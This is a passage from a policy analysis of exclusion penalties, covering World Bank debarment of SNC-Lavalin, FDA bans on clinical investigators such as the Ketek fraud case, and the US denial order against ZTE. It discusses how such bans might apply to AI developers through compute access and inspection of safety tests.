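Debarred firms can also lose private work because, as Diamant and colleagues note, business partners check public debarment lists before signing contracts. But an exclusion may also replace another penalty. In a 2013 case they cite, Norway dropped criminal sanctions against the engineering firm Norconsult because the Bank had already acted and a further penalty might have been disproportionate. A regulator that plans to impose both a fine and an exclusion may therefore end up with only one.

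### SNC-Lavalin, 2013 to 2021

The Bank's best-known case concerned two projects involving the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin (now AtkinsRéalis). World Bank (2013) described bribery schemes involving officials in Bangladesh, where the company was seeking work on the Padma bridge. While investigating these schemes, the Bank learned of further misconduct in a Cambodian power project. In all, it accused the company of conspiring to pay bribes and making misrepresentations in its bids. The Bank referred the Bangladesh evidence to the Canadian police before finishing its own investigation. It also temporarily suspended one SNC-Lavalin unit. Devex's *World Bank temporarily suspends SNC-Lavalin unit* reported the suspension a month after the company's chief executive resigned over 56 million Canadian dollars in payments to unidentified agents.

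SNC-Lavalin settled with the Bank on 17 April 2013, so the Sanctions Board never tested the evidence. The Bank debarred over 100 affiliates and the subsidiary SNC-Lavalin Inc., which accounted for more than 60% of the group's business. The debarment was for ten years, the longest the Bank had agreed to in a settlement, but the company could reduce it to eight by meeting all the settlement's conditions. The rest of the group received conditional non-debarment for the same period, so it could keep bidding unless it broke the agreement. The debarment also qualified for cross-debarment.

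The settlement included no fine. SNC-Lavalin (2013) described its specific terms as confidential and disclosed only a general duty to cooperate with the Bank on compliance. The Bank said that the company had promised to continue improving its compliance programme. The only detailed source is SNC-Lavalin (2021), the company's own list of its reforms, which may not match the Bank's conditions exactly. In 2013 the company appointed a chief integrity officer who reported to the board, and set up an investigation team separate from its internal auditors. From 2014 it checked the integrity of all third parties and considered integrity when awarding managers' bonuses. It also replaced managers and directors, made staff certify each year that they followed its code of conduct, and opened an anonymous reporting line run by an outside provider.

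The Bank lifted its sanctions on SNC-Lavalin in April 2021, after an assessment by its own staff and an independent monitor. The company had served the eight-year minimum, but its announcement on 20 April described the decision as an "early lifting", two years before the ten-year maximum.

The debarment's direct cost to SNC-Lavalin was probably small. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *SNC-Lavalin settles with World Bank over Bangladesh bridge* reported the company's estimate that international development projects had historically brought in 1% of its revenue. Losing all of that for eight years would have cost it about 8% of one year's revenue, and far less in profit. Part of the group could still bid, which would have reduced the loss. Cross-debarment also did not bind Canada's government. In December 2015 SNC-Lavalin signed an administrative agreement with the government, supervised by an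 independent monitor, and kept its federal contracts.

A loss of that size seems too small to explain eight years of reform. The company was also facing Canadian charges of fraud and corruption in Libya, which it settled in 2019 with a C$280 million fine, according to The Canadian Press' *SNC-Lavalin no longer on the World Bank's blacklist* (2021). As with BP, several authorities were pressing for reform at once, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. Damage to the company's reputation may also have mattered more than the lost contracts.

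### Evidence on penalties and on deterrence

McLean, Ha and Jung's *Crime and Punishment in Development Banks* uses records of 1,670 firms and individuals that the Bank sanctioned between fiscal years 2003 and 2023, including cross-debarments. It has no data for 2008 and counts SNC-Lavalin and its affiliates as a single case.

McLean and colleagues found that sanctions were more common among firms from countries with higher political corruption, as measured by the V-Dem research project, and from countries that gave more Bank-financed contracts to domestic suppliers. They suggest that local firms know which officials to approach and find it easier to offer a bribe.

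They then analysed the length of 1,629 debarments. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, democracy, the value of Bank-financed contracts, voting power at the Bank and closeness to the United States. Firms received longer debarments when their home country was more corrupt or gave more contracts to its own suppliers. They estimate that an increase of 0.1 on the corruption index, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with a debarment about 20% longer.

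McLean and colleagues interpret the longer debarments as a signal to governments, which the Bank does not sanction directly. That would be hard on a firm whose offence was no worse than that of a competitor from another country. But their models do not control for the seriousness of the misconduct, so the longer debarments may reflect worse offences. Firms from countries with more voting power at the Bank also had shorter debarments in one of their two models, but the effect was not statistically significant in the other.

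This evidence shows how the Bank sets penalties, but it cannot show whether they deter anyone, because the data contain only offences that a bank detected and punished. A fall in sanctions could mean less bribery or fewer investigations. Recorded sanctions rose after 2011, which McLean and colleagues attribute to stronger enforcement and the start of cross-debarment. They also found that countries with more sanctions in one year tended to have more in the next. Strong deterrence would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but investigators may have been working through several firms in the same country.

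To isolate deterrence, researchers would need to compare how firms bid before and after a debarment, and do the same for similar firms that face no threat of debarment by the Bank. The start of cross-debarment might provide a test, since it suddenly raised the penalty for misconduct for firms that worked for several of the banks. McLean and colleagues made neither comparison. The laboratory experiment on bid-rigging described earlier did measure deterrence, but its participants were not Bank contractors.

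### Small firms, large firms and proportionality

Critics object that small firms bear most of the debarments while large ones settle. Settlements have become more common. The National Law Review reported that 39 of the 224 parties sanctioned from 2007 to 2013 (about 17%) had settled. By June 2025, settlements accounted for 263 of the Bank's 850 sanctions to date, which implies that they made up roughly 36% of those added since 2013. Half of the 850 were imposed after the officer's recommendation went uncontested, and the Sanctions Board decided the other 162 cases.

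These figures do not show the size of the firms, and a firm that settles can still be debarred. Of the 28 debarments in fiscal year 2025, 16 came from settlements, including settlements with two suppliers in St Lucia and a pipe distributor in Brazil. The settled debarments averaged about 28 months, compared with about 30 for the uncontested ones. SNC-Lavalin, a very large firm, accepted a ten-year debarment as part of its settlement.

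The objection is more persuasive about firms that avoid debarment altogether. All four parties that the Bank sanctioned but left eligible in fiscal year 2025 had settled. One of them, the Indian consulting arm of the multinational IQVIA, also paid $200,000 in restitution. Bouygues Bâtiment International, part of a French construction group, received a 12-month conditional non-debarment over an airport project in Madagascar, according to Zawya's *World Bank Group Sanctions Bouygues Bâtiment International*. World Bank (2022) announced a settlement over the same project that would move ADP International, an airport operator, from debarment to conditional non-debarment.

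Several mitigating factors in the World Bank's guidelines cost money, which favours large firms even though the guidelines do not mention size as a reason for leniency. A large company can pay for an internal investigation and a compliance department, both of which count in its favour. It can also have a subsidiary take the exclusion while the rest of the group keeps bidding. Officials may consider a firm's capacity when they set conditions, which should help small firms, but one that cannot afford the required compliance programme may stay excluded long after its minimum term.

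The World Bank answers complaints about proportionality by saying that its officials fit each sanction to the offence. The Bank's *Is debarment for fraud 'fair and appropriate'?* (2022), written by two lawyers who serve the Sanctions Board, reviewed 30 decisions from fiscal years 2015 to 2022 in which fraud was the only allegation. The Board cleared six of the 39 respondents and gave the other 33 sanctions ranging from a reprimand to a debarment of at least six years. It treated fraud more severely when, for instance, a firm had repeatedly misrepresented its qualifications to supply medical devices.

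That range shows that the Board distinguishes between offences. It does not resolve the complaint about size, because the same debarment can have very different effects. A three-year ban would have little effect on a company that earns 1% of its revenue from development projects, but Diamant and colleagues warn that it can threaten the survival of a firm that depends on them. The Board also reviews only the cases of firms that appeal, about 21% in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Mayer Brown notes that the Board often imposed shorter debarments than the officer had recommended, so some firms that did not appeal may have served longer debarments than they would have if they had appealed.

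## FDA bans on clinical investigators and exclusion from research funding

Unlike the World Bank, which mostly excludes firms, the FDA mostly excludes people. Many of them are clinical investigators, the doctors and other researchers who run a trial at a site, give patients the experimental product and record what happens. A company, called the sponsor, normally supplies the product and pays for the work. If an investigator invents patients or hides side effects, patients in the trial may be harmed, and the FDA may approve a dangerous drug based on false data.

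The FDA can disqualify a clinical investigator under its own regulations or debar them under the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which Congress passed after generic drug companies had bribed FDA staff and tampered with tests. The table draws on two reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Oversight of Clinical Investigators* in 2009. The minority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008) for Joe Barton, a Republican critic of the agency.

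| | Disqualification | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | Repeated or deliberate violations, or false data | A criminal conviction connected with drugs |
| Who can face it | Clinical investigators | Anyone in the drug industry, and generic drug companies |
| What the person loses | Access to experimental products, and so the ability to run trials | Any work for a company with an approved or pending drug application |
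| How long it lasts | Until reinstatement | Permanently after a federal felony connected with drugs; otherwise up to five years per offence |

Employers help enforce debarment. A company must certify in its drug applications that it did not use a debarred person's services, and it faces civil penalties if it knowingly uses them. The FDA debarred 71 people but no companies in the first 15 years of the act.

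### From inspection to reinstatement

A disqualification case starts with an inspection, which may be routine or may follow a tip. According to FDA's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2022), the agency generally considers acting when violations have put patients at unreasonable risk, seriously compromised their rights or made the data unreliable. The case then goes through these steps:

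1. The FDA centre responsible for the product sends the investigator a notice that sets out the allegations and asks for an explanation.
2. The investigator replies in writing or at an informal meeting. If the centre accepts the explanation, the case ends.
3. Otherwise the FDA offers a hearing. It can still refuse to hold one if the investigator raises no genuine dispute about the facts. A dispute over whether changes to trial data were honest corrections or fraud might qualify.
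4. A presiding officer hears both sides and recommends a decision.
5. The head of the FDA, the Commissioner, decides.
6. A disqualified investigator can later apply for reinstatement, and must give adequate assurances of future compliance.

The investigator can end the case at any time before the Commissioner's decision by signing a consent agreement. Some agreements amount to full disqualification, while others let the investigator continue under restrictions, such as supervision by someone acceptable to the FDA.

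The standard of fault for disqualification is fairly low. The FDA explained in Federal Register (2012) that "repeatedly" means more than once, even within a single study, and that "deliberately" includes reckless disregard for the rules. It reasoned that disqualification exists to prevent risk, not to punish, so recklessness matters even if the investigator didn't intend to break the rules. US contracting officials use the test of present responsibility for much the same purpose.

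Health Imaging's *Scrutinized FDA bars larger number of clinical trial investigators* points out that an investigator can carry on working until the FDA reaches its decision, unlike a federal contractor that receives a notice of proposed debarment. The FDA sends the first notice to the sponsor and to the ethics board overseeing the trial, and publishes it online, so a sponsor can stop using the investigator sooner, but the legal protection depends on the agency working quickly.

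Disqualification also affects the investigator's past work. The FDA looks for every application that contains the investigator's data, no matter how old, and checks whether the remaining data still support the product's approval. Evidence from other sites is often enough to keep the product on the market.

### What the 2009 review found

GAO examined the FDA's files on all 18 debarment cases against investigators and their staff since 1992, and on all 52 disqualification cases opened between January 1998 and September 2008. It timed debarments from the conviction and disqualifications from the first notice, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

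| | Debarment | Disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 18 | 52 |
| Completed by 5 November 2008 | 11 | 47 |
| Median time for completed cases | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Shortest completed case | Just over 1 year | 26 days |
| Longest completed case | Just over 6 years | More than 10 years |
| Longest case still open | Nearly 11 years | More than 7 years |

Most of the delay came from ordinary administrative failings. In 14 of the 18 debarment cases, officials blamed competing priorities, such as drafting regulations. The FDA had set itself no deadlines, and the only legal deadline gave it five years from the conviction to start a case. Debarment staff learned about convictions informally, such as through emails sent a few times a year. In one instance they heard in August 2007 about a conviction from December 2003, even though the FDA's own criminal investigators had worked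 on the case.

The oldest open case concerned an investigator convicted on 53 state counts in December 1997. Among other things, he had bribed an employee to conceal a trial participant's attempted suicide. GAO found no recorded activity in the file for a stretch of more than four years and eight months. The FDA had still not debarred him nearly six years after he left prison.

Investigators could also delay a ban by contesting it. Those who signed a consent agreement without a contest were banned within a year. The five cases in which the FDA ruled on an investigator's request for a hearing took about four to ten years. Even a guilty investigator therefore had a reason to request one. Parallel criminal cases caused further delay, partly because prosecutors were holding documents the FDA needed.

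Newer disqualification cases appeared to move much faster. The median time to complete a case fell from 2.8 years for cases opened in 1998–2001 to 0.9 years for 2002–2005 and 0.5 years for 2006–2008. Part of the last drop is an artefact of counting only completed cases. A case opened in 2007 that took four years would not have been finished when GAO counted, and three of the 16 newest cases were still open.

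Debarment remained slow. The House staff calculated that, since 2000, the FDA had taken an average of 38 months after a conviction just to propose a debarment. They contrasted this with about eight months at the Federal Communications Commission, but that figure measures a different stage, from proposal to final order. They argued more convincingly that the FDA was inconsistent. It took about ten months after sentencing to debar a pharmacist who had diluted cancer drugs, but almost five years after the conviction of a doctor who had diluted vaccines, it had taken no action against him.

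GAO also found gaps in who and what the bans covered. An investigator disqualified from testing drugs could still test medical devices, and one disqualified from testing devices could still test drugs. One disqualified investigator had falsely reported giving experimental vaccines to infants and had failed to report that some participants were hospitalized, but could still run device trials. The FDA could not disqualify the coordinators and junior investigators who worked under the lead investigator, and a disqualified investigator could take one of those jobs. The FDA also had no power to debar people from the device industry, so it could not debar an investigator who had advertised an unapproved eye laser as FDA-approved and falsified patients' records.

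Consent agreements could close some of these gaps because the FDA could negotiate their terms. Of the 35 that GAO reviewed, 15 barred the investigator from every kind of experimental product the FDA regulates. Another 19 generally let the investigator continue under other restrictions, such as a limit on the number of trials.

### Changes since the review

GAO made three recommendations, and the FDA carried out two. The FDA's 2012 rule extended disqualification across product types, so an investigator disqualified from drug studies can no longer run any study that supports an application for an FDA-regulated product, including devices, infant formula and tobacco. The agency also set deadlines and began tracking cases against them. For instance, it now aims to finish a debarment within 350 days of the conviction if the person doesn't request a hearing. All seven such debarments completed in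 GAO's sample had taken longer.

The third recommendation, to give the FDA power to debar people from the device industry, needed a new law. FDAnews' *House Bill Would Let FDA Debar Device Researchers* (2009) reported on a bill from Barton that would have granted this power and cut the five-year limit for debarment to one year. Congress did not pass the bill, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented after the FDA reported in July 2013 that it had taken no further action.

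Political pressure seems to have sped up disqualification even before the review appeared. FDA's *Disqualified/Totally Restricted List for Clinical Investigators* (2009) contains 11 disqualifications dated 2008, compared with seven in the previous three years combined. The Scientist's *FDA investigators banned* attributed the faster pace to criticism that the agency acted too slowly. FDA's current *Clinical Investigators* page links to a database with each case's status and main documents, but gives no annual totals or processing times, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

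### The Ketek investigator

Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell, a family doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more participants than any other investigator in a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. According to FDA (2007), the letter offering her a hearing, the agency's criminal investigators found that she had submitted forms for 407 people, of whom more than 200 had not taken part and one did not exist. The charges also included substituting one person's blood for another's. The dates come from that letter, the 2009 list, and FDA's *Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell; Denial of Hearing; Debarment Order* (2008).

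| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2001 to March 2002 | Campbell completes the forms |
| October 2002 | The FDA inspects her site |
| August 2003 | A grand jury indicts her on 21 counts |
| October 2003 | She pleads guilty to one count of mail fraud |
| March 2004 | A court sentences her to 57 months in prison |
| May 2006 | The FDA opens the disqualification case |
| February 2007 | The FDA proposes debarment |
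| April 2007 | She discusses both cases with the FDA by telephone from prison |
| December 2007 | The FDA offers a hearing on disqualification |
| 8 May 2008 | The FDA disqualifies her |
| 2 September 2008 | The FDA debars her permanently |

The FDA disqualified her more than five and a half years after the inspection and debarred her nearly four and a half years after her sentencing. The debarment should have been simple, because the only factual question was whether a court had convicted her. Prison probably kept her out of research for most of that time. But for the 17 months between the inspection and her sentencing, no FDA bar prevented her from joining another trial.

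The sponsor, Aventis, could have noticed the fraud earlier. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reported that none of her participants had withdrawn or lost contact with the trial, and that another site in Gadsden had enrolled only 12 people. The company responded that it learned of the fraud only after submitting the study to the FDA, and that the FDA's criminal investigators had tools that sponsors may lack.

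Aventis paid Campbell $400 per patient, or about $163,000 if it paid for all 407. The court ordered her to pay about $1.48 million in fines and restitution. If the whole fee were profit, the expected fines and restitution alone would outweigh it if she thought she had at least an 11% chance of being caught. Prison and the loss of her career would lower that threshold.

The actual chance may have been much smaller for most investigators. According to a government report cited by Health Imaging, the FDA inspected less than 1% of 350,000 trial sites between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. At a 1% chance, the penalty would need to exceed $16 million to outweigh the same gain. Campbell's risk was surely higher than 1%, since a site with 400 patients attracts attention, but an investigator who invented five patients would be much harder to spot. Slow exclusion also weakens deterrence if investigators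 care less about losses years away. The FDA did not send another Ketek investigator a disqualification notice until March 2010, according to FDAnews' *FDA Moves to Disqualify Ketek Trial Investigator* (2010).

### Losing research grants, and what excluded people do next

Researchers can also lose federal funding. The Office of Research Integrity, which belongs to the same government department as the FDA, oversees misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service. Misconduct here means fabricating or falsifying data, or plagiarising. A university normally investigates first, and the office then reviews its findings. The department can require supervision of the researcher's work, keep them off its advisory committees, or debar them from federal funding for a period. Debarment applies at other agencies too, as it does for contractors. The office publishes the names of people currently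 under sanction.

A grant ban and an FDA disqualification stop different activities. A researcher who loses federal grants may still get private funding, and a disqualified investigator may still do laboratory work that does not involve experimental products.

The FDA's 2009 list includes about 136 people disqualified since 1964, only eight of whom are marked as reinstated. Two of the eight regained their eligibility after a month, in 1966, and two others served fixed terms of three years. No one disqualified after 1987 is marked as reinstated. Those not reinstated did not necessarily reoffend or even want to return, since some will have retired or moved to other work.

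At least one debarred person returned to the industry in breach of his ban. The FDA permanently debarred John Copanos, the owner of a drug company, in 1996. A year later the president of another firm, Consolidated Pharmaceutical Group, swore that Copanos no longer had any connection with it. According to House staff, federal investigators later found that he was substantially involved in running the firm. A court convicted the president of making false statements, and Copanos of conspiracy in 2003. The FDA discovered the breach only because of a tip, which suggests that a ban on working for a firm needs its own monitoring.

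One case is not enough to estimate a reoffending rate. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) noted that little research had examined whether investigators even continue to run trials after the FDA writes to them about significant violations.

### Whether to bar individuals

A personal ban applies directly to the decision-maker. It would give Coffee's middle manager a career risk to weigh against the risk of missing his profit target, and the ban would still apply at his next employer. It also spares the customers and colleagues who would be hurt if the whole firm were excluded.

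But a company can replace the person and keep the practices that encouraged the offence. Barring Campbell did not change how Aventis paid or monitored its investigators, although the FDA separately sent the company a warning letter. In a large organisation, officials may also find it easier to prove what a junior employee did than what an executive knew, so the ban may fall on the wrong person. A permanent ban gives the offender little reason to reform. A mistaken ban can end an innocent person's career, which is a good reason to hold hearings even though they cause delay.

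The 1992 act has an answer to the problem of executives. The FDA can debar a senior manager who knew about a crime at the company, knew it was illegal and failed to report it or take other appropriate action, even if no court has convicted the manager. This power is one of several that the FDA may use at its discretion. It used all of them together only nine times in 15 years, so there is little experience of whether the threat changes how executives behave. (Whether a new rule should target the firm, the individual or both is a separate question.)

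### What would carry over to AI researchers

The FDA's bans work because the agency knows who ran each trial, can inspect the data, and regulates a product that passes through controlled channels. AI development has good digital records and one input that governments can partly control, but it generally lacks routine inspection and named individuals who are responsible for the work.

Each site in a drug trial has an investigator in charge. The FDA keeps a file of the investigators named in submissions, and FDA's *Clinical Investigator Status (Biologics)* publicly lists those inspected, updated to the end of 2025. Large teams, by contrast, build frontier models, and the decision to skip a safety test might involve engineers, product managers and the chief executive. The company's internal records may show who approved it, but a regulator would do better to require each developer to name a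 responsible person in advance. That person would need real authority over the release, because otherwise the company could appoint someone just to take the blame.

AI safety tests are in some ways easier to inspect than drug trials. Inspectors of drug trials have to piece together what happened from several records. FDA Law Blog's *When the Math Isn't Mathin'* (2026) describes how the FDA compares these records, and it advises trial staff to check returned experimental products against the paperwork. Computer logs can record an AI safety test in much more detail, and an inspector with access to the same version of the model could run the test again, which is impossible with a patient's original treatment. But an inspector needs a legal right to see the logs and the model, and few of the public bodies that test AI have enforcement powers. Developers can also delete or alter logs, so a rule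 would have to require them to preserve the originals.

The comparison with AI is weakest on control of supplies. A sponsor must not send experimental drugs to a disqualified investigator, who usually has no other source. The nearest equivalent in AI is large-scale computing power, since training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. A cloud provider could refuse a barred person an account, and a developer could withdraw their access to its computers. Neither measure would stop the person from advising a team informally, working abroad or modifying a model that anyone can download. A ban could therefore keep someone out of a senior post at a frontier developer much more easily than out of AI research. Losing federal grants would matter even less to most people in such posts, because private money pays for their work.

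The FDA also has leverage because drug companies need its approval to sell a new drug, which gives them a strong reason to avoid an investigator whose data the agency may reject. A US developer can generally release an AI model without a regulator's approval. A regulator could copy the FDA's approach by refusing safety evidence prepared under a barred person's direction, but this would work only where developers must submit such evidence before releasing a model.

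## ZTE: a fine, then a ban on American supplies

In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE had agreed a year earlier to penalties of more than $1 billion for breaking US export controls, and had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. Because ZTE was fined and then excluded for linked conduct, its case allows a more direct comparison of fines and exclusion than BP's or SNC-Lavalin's.

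### The 2017 settlement and its suspended ban

Export controls restrict where American goods may go, even after a foreign company has bought them. ZTE used American equipment to build telecoms networks in Iran, despite a US embargo, and also shipped equipment to North Korea. The Iranian business was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, described this history in a Federal Register order. ZTE's legal department drafted a memorandum in 2011 on how to evade the rules, and the chief executive at the time approved it. In early 2016, while the Bureau was investigating, ZTE formed a team to destroy records of the Iranian business. Each member had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking it.

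In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The penalties included the largest civil penalty in any Commerce export-control case, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). The Bureau suspended $300 million of its share of the penalties, so ZTE paid $892 million. Fortune (2017) reported that without the fine ZTE would have made a profit of 3.8 billion yuan in 2016, or roughly $550 million. The payment was more than one and a half times that amount.

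The settlement also contained a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which the Bureau suspended on condition that ZTE commit no further violations, submit six audit reports and answer the Bureau's questions truthfully. A suspended ban resembles a suspended prison sentence. The company keeps trading, and if it breaks a condition, officials need to show only the breach, because they have already settled the original offence.

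ZTE broke the condition about truthfulness within four months. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials. In February 2018, the Bureau asked for details, including about bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and that all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

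ZTE asked why it would knowingly risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to protect some bonuses. The Bureau replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation and that its motives did not excuse the lies. One possible explanation, based on Coffee's example of the middle manager, is that whoever left the bonuses alone avoided a quarrel with colleagues while the company bore the risk of the ban.

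The Bureau also considered collecting the suspended $300 million instead. It concluded that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, paying about a third as much again was unlikely to reform it. But the threat of a seven-year ban had not made ZTE truthful either, since ZTE was under that threat when it sent the July 2017 letter. The Bureau did not accuse ZTE of new illegal exports after the settlement, so the fine may still have stopped the original offence.

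### How a denial order works

The Bureau activated the ban on 15 April 2018, 33 days after notifying ZTE that it might. ZTE had little basis to contest the ban because it had accepted the conditions in advance and admitted the false statements.

This kind of ban is called a denial order. The named company may not buy, receive, use or finance any goods, software or technology exported from the United States and covered by the export regulations. Nobody else may export such items to the company, help it acquire them, or service the ones it already has. A supplier that delivers anyway itself breaks the law, so the Bureau can enforce the order through suppliers without controlling what happens inside the company's factories.

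The ban on ZTE extended beyond advanced technology to off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) explained. Steptoe's *ZTE Denial Order Imposed* pointed out that a technician could not legally use a controlled American item to service ZTE's equipment, even if the rules did not cover the equipment itself.

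American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips for its phones, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. Losing a quarter of its components can cut a manufacturer's output by much more than a quarter, because a phone cannot be sold without a processor. Finding a new supplier may also mean redesigning the product.

ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018), a stock exchange filing of 9 May, stated that the company's "major operating activities" had ceased but that it still had sufficient cash. The denial order stopped ZTE from operating in less than a month, while it was still solvent, whereas a fine would have had to exhaust its cash to do the same.

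### What 89 days cost

The ban lasted 89 days, until 13 July 2018. ZTE reported a net loss of 6.98 billion yuan for the year, which it attributed mainly to a new $1 billion penalty and to losses connected with the halt. It had made a profit of 4.3 billion yuan in 2017, according to Telecompaper's *ZTE confirms FY loss of CNY 7 billion, sees return to profit* (2019). Revenue fell by more than 21% in 2018.

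ZTE's change from profit to loss was about 11.3 billion yuan, and the new penalty accounts for about 6.7 billion of that. The remaining 4.6 billion yuan, or about $700 million, includes a 1.1 billion yuan write-down on ZTE's stake in the phone company Nubia, which may have had other causes. If ZTE would otherwise have repeated its 2017 profit, the ban itself cost it roughly $500 million to $700 million. That is less than either fine, but the loss built up in under three months, and the order had almost seven years left to run.

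ZTE recovered quickly once supplies resumed. It returned to a small profit in the third quarter of 2018, and its revenue reached 101.5 billion yuan in 2020, close to the level before the ban, according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed US Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025).

### The second settlement

ZTE regained access to American supplies by paying money and giving up control over its management. The table compares the terms it accepted in 2017 with those in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018), signed on 7 June.

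| Term | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce penalty | $661 million, with $300 million suspended | $1.761 billion: $361 million already paid, $1 billion in new money and $400 million in escrow |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Audit reports to the Bureau | Six | Nine |
| Outside supervision | A court monitor for three years | The court monitor, plus a coordinator chosen by the Bureau for ten years |
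| Management | Departure of four officials under the plea agreement | Replacement of both boards and dismissal of all senior leaders at or above senior vice president |

The $400 million is in escrow at an American bank, so if ZTE breaks the agreement, the Bureau can take it without having to collect from a company in China. ZTE gets the money back if it complies for ten years.

The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leadership and to the Bureau, has access to the company's records and staff, and has at least six assistants, all at ZTE's expense. ZTE also had to disclose any Chinese government ownership and let US officials check where American goods ended up inside China. ZTE has no right of administrative appeal if the Bureau activates the new ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the old ban once ZTE had paid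 the $1 billion and funded the escrow account. Unlike a firm under the World Bank's conditional release, ZTE could buy American supplies again before it had completed most of the reforms.

### Leverage or retreat

On one reading, the ban worked where the fine had failed. After paying $892 million, ZTE had not cut its staff's bonuses. Less than two months into the ban, it agreed to remove its entire top management and accept ten years of supervision by a foreign government. A company seems unlikely to accept those terms to avoid another $300 million fine. The ban was effective because ZTE needed American parts and could not replace them in time.

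On the other reading, the government gave up a severe sanction for political reasons. In May 2018 President Trump instructed the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business (International Trade Insights, *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE with Largest Fine*, 2018). He was negotiating with China over trade at the time, and Fortune (2018) reported that rescuing ZTE was one of China's priorities in the talks. The United States also wanted China's help before a summit with North Korea on 12 June, five days after the settlement. Members of Congress objected that ZTE threatened national security, and senators prepared to vote on blocking the deal, but the Bureau lifted the ban in July.

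Both readings are partly true. The terms were much stricter than those of 2017, so the government did not simply surrender. But Trump intervened before ZTE had agreed to them. In April the Bureau had argued that ZTE's promises were worthless and that paying more money would not reform the company, yet two months later the Bureau accepted new promises and $1 billion.

A ban's deterrent effect depends on how long the next company expects it to last. ZTE served less than 4% of its seven-year term. A company that expected the same treatment would fear losing a few months' business and making a large payment, which is a heavy penalty but far less severe than being put out of business. Most companies cannot count on a government making their survival a condition of a trade deal, so the threat probably weakened most for large firms backed by powerful states. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross insisted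 that the threat survived, saying in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine to Get Back* (2018) that "We still retain the power to shut them down again".

### Compliance under the new management

ZTE's later record is mixed. In 2018 the court extended its criminal probation from three years to the maximum of five. In March 2021 prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a former ZTE research director and a university professor of visa fraud. The two had allegedly brought Chinese nationals to the United States on university visas to do research for ZTE. ZTE was not a defendant, but the judge supervising its probation held it legally responsible for the director's actions, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*.

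The alleged fraud ran from at least 2014 to 2018, so most of it predated the new management. The court monitor's findings are stronger evidence against the claim that exclusion reformed the company. The monitor found that ZTE had not introduced compliance programmes at every subsidiary, had failed to correct improper exports of controlled items, and relied on compliance software that was flawed or untested. ZTE's cooperation with the monitor also declined around the time of the indictment, more than two years after the change of leadership. The judge summarised ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes", according to a letter from Senator Marco Rubio (2022) to the Commerce and Justice Departments.

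The judge nevertheless let the probation end on schedule in March 2022, because he could not extend it. ZTE's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 60% (Freifeld, 2022, *US judge rules in favor of China's ZTE, ending probation*). The Commerce agreement remained in force, and its suspended ban runs until June 2028.

In December 2025 The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, described a Justice Department investigation into whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts. A settlement might cost ZTE more than $1 billion. The Commerce Department was examining whether the suspected bribery had also violated the 2018 agreement, which could allow it to reimpose the ban. One source said the latest suspected bribery took place in 2018, so this case too may provide little evidence about the company's later conduct.

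ZTE still buys chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD, so a new ban would hurt it. Its Hong Kong shares fell 13.1% when it confirmed it was in talks with the Justice Department, although investors may have feared a fine as much as a ban. Neither department appears to have announced an outcome since. ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), approved in March 2026, reports that the company is growing again and expanding into computing equipment for AI.

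### Chips and cloud computing

An AI developer that rents its computing power from one or two cloud companies depends on its suppliers at least as much as ZTE did. If a regulator ordered those companies to stop serving it, the developer could within hours lose the ability to train or run its models. The regulator would also have only a few suppliers to supervise. A ban on chip sales would act more slowly, because a developer with its own data centre can keep using the chips it has already installed, whereas ZTE needed new parts for every phone it made. Banning repairs as well, as the denial order did, would make those chips harder to keep running over time.

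The legal power used against ZTE is better suited to a foreign developer that relies on American technology than to an American one. The order against ZTE covered items exported, or due to be exported, from the United States. An American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas isn't importing or exporting anything, so cutting off its domestic supplies would need a different law.

ZTE's offence was also much easier to connect to the penalty. It had sent American goods to forbidden places, and the government responded by denying it American goods. The Bureau did not have to decide whether ZTE's phones were safe, whereas a regulator enforcing AI safety rules might have to judge whether a test was adequate, or whether a model was dangerous enough to justify shutting off a company's computers. Experts could reasonably disagree on such questions. The closest parallel is the breach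 that triggered the ban, which was a false statement to the government. An AI developer could also tell a regulator that it had run a test or dismissed an executive when it hadn't, and officials could check that claim against records without settling any scientific dispute.

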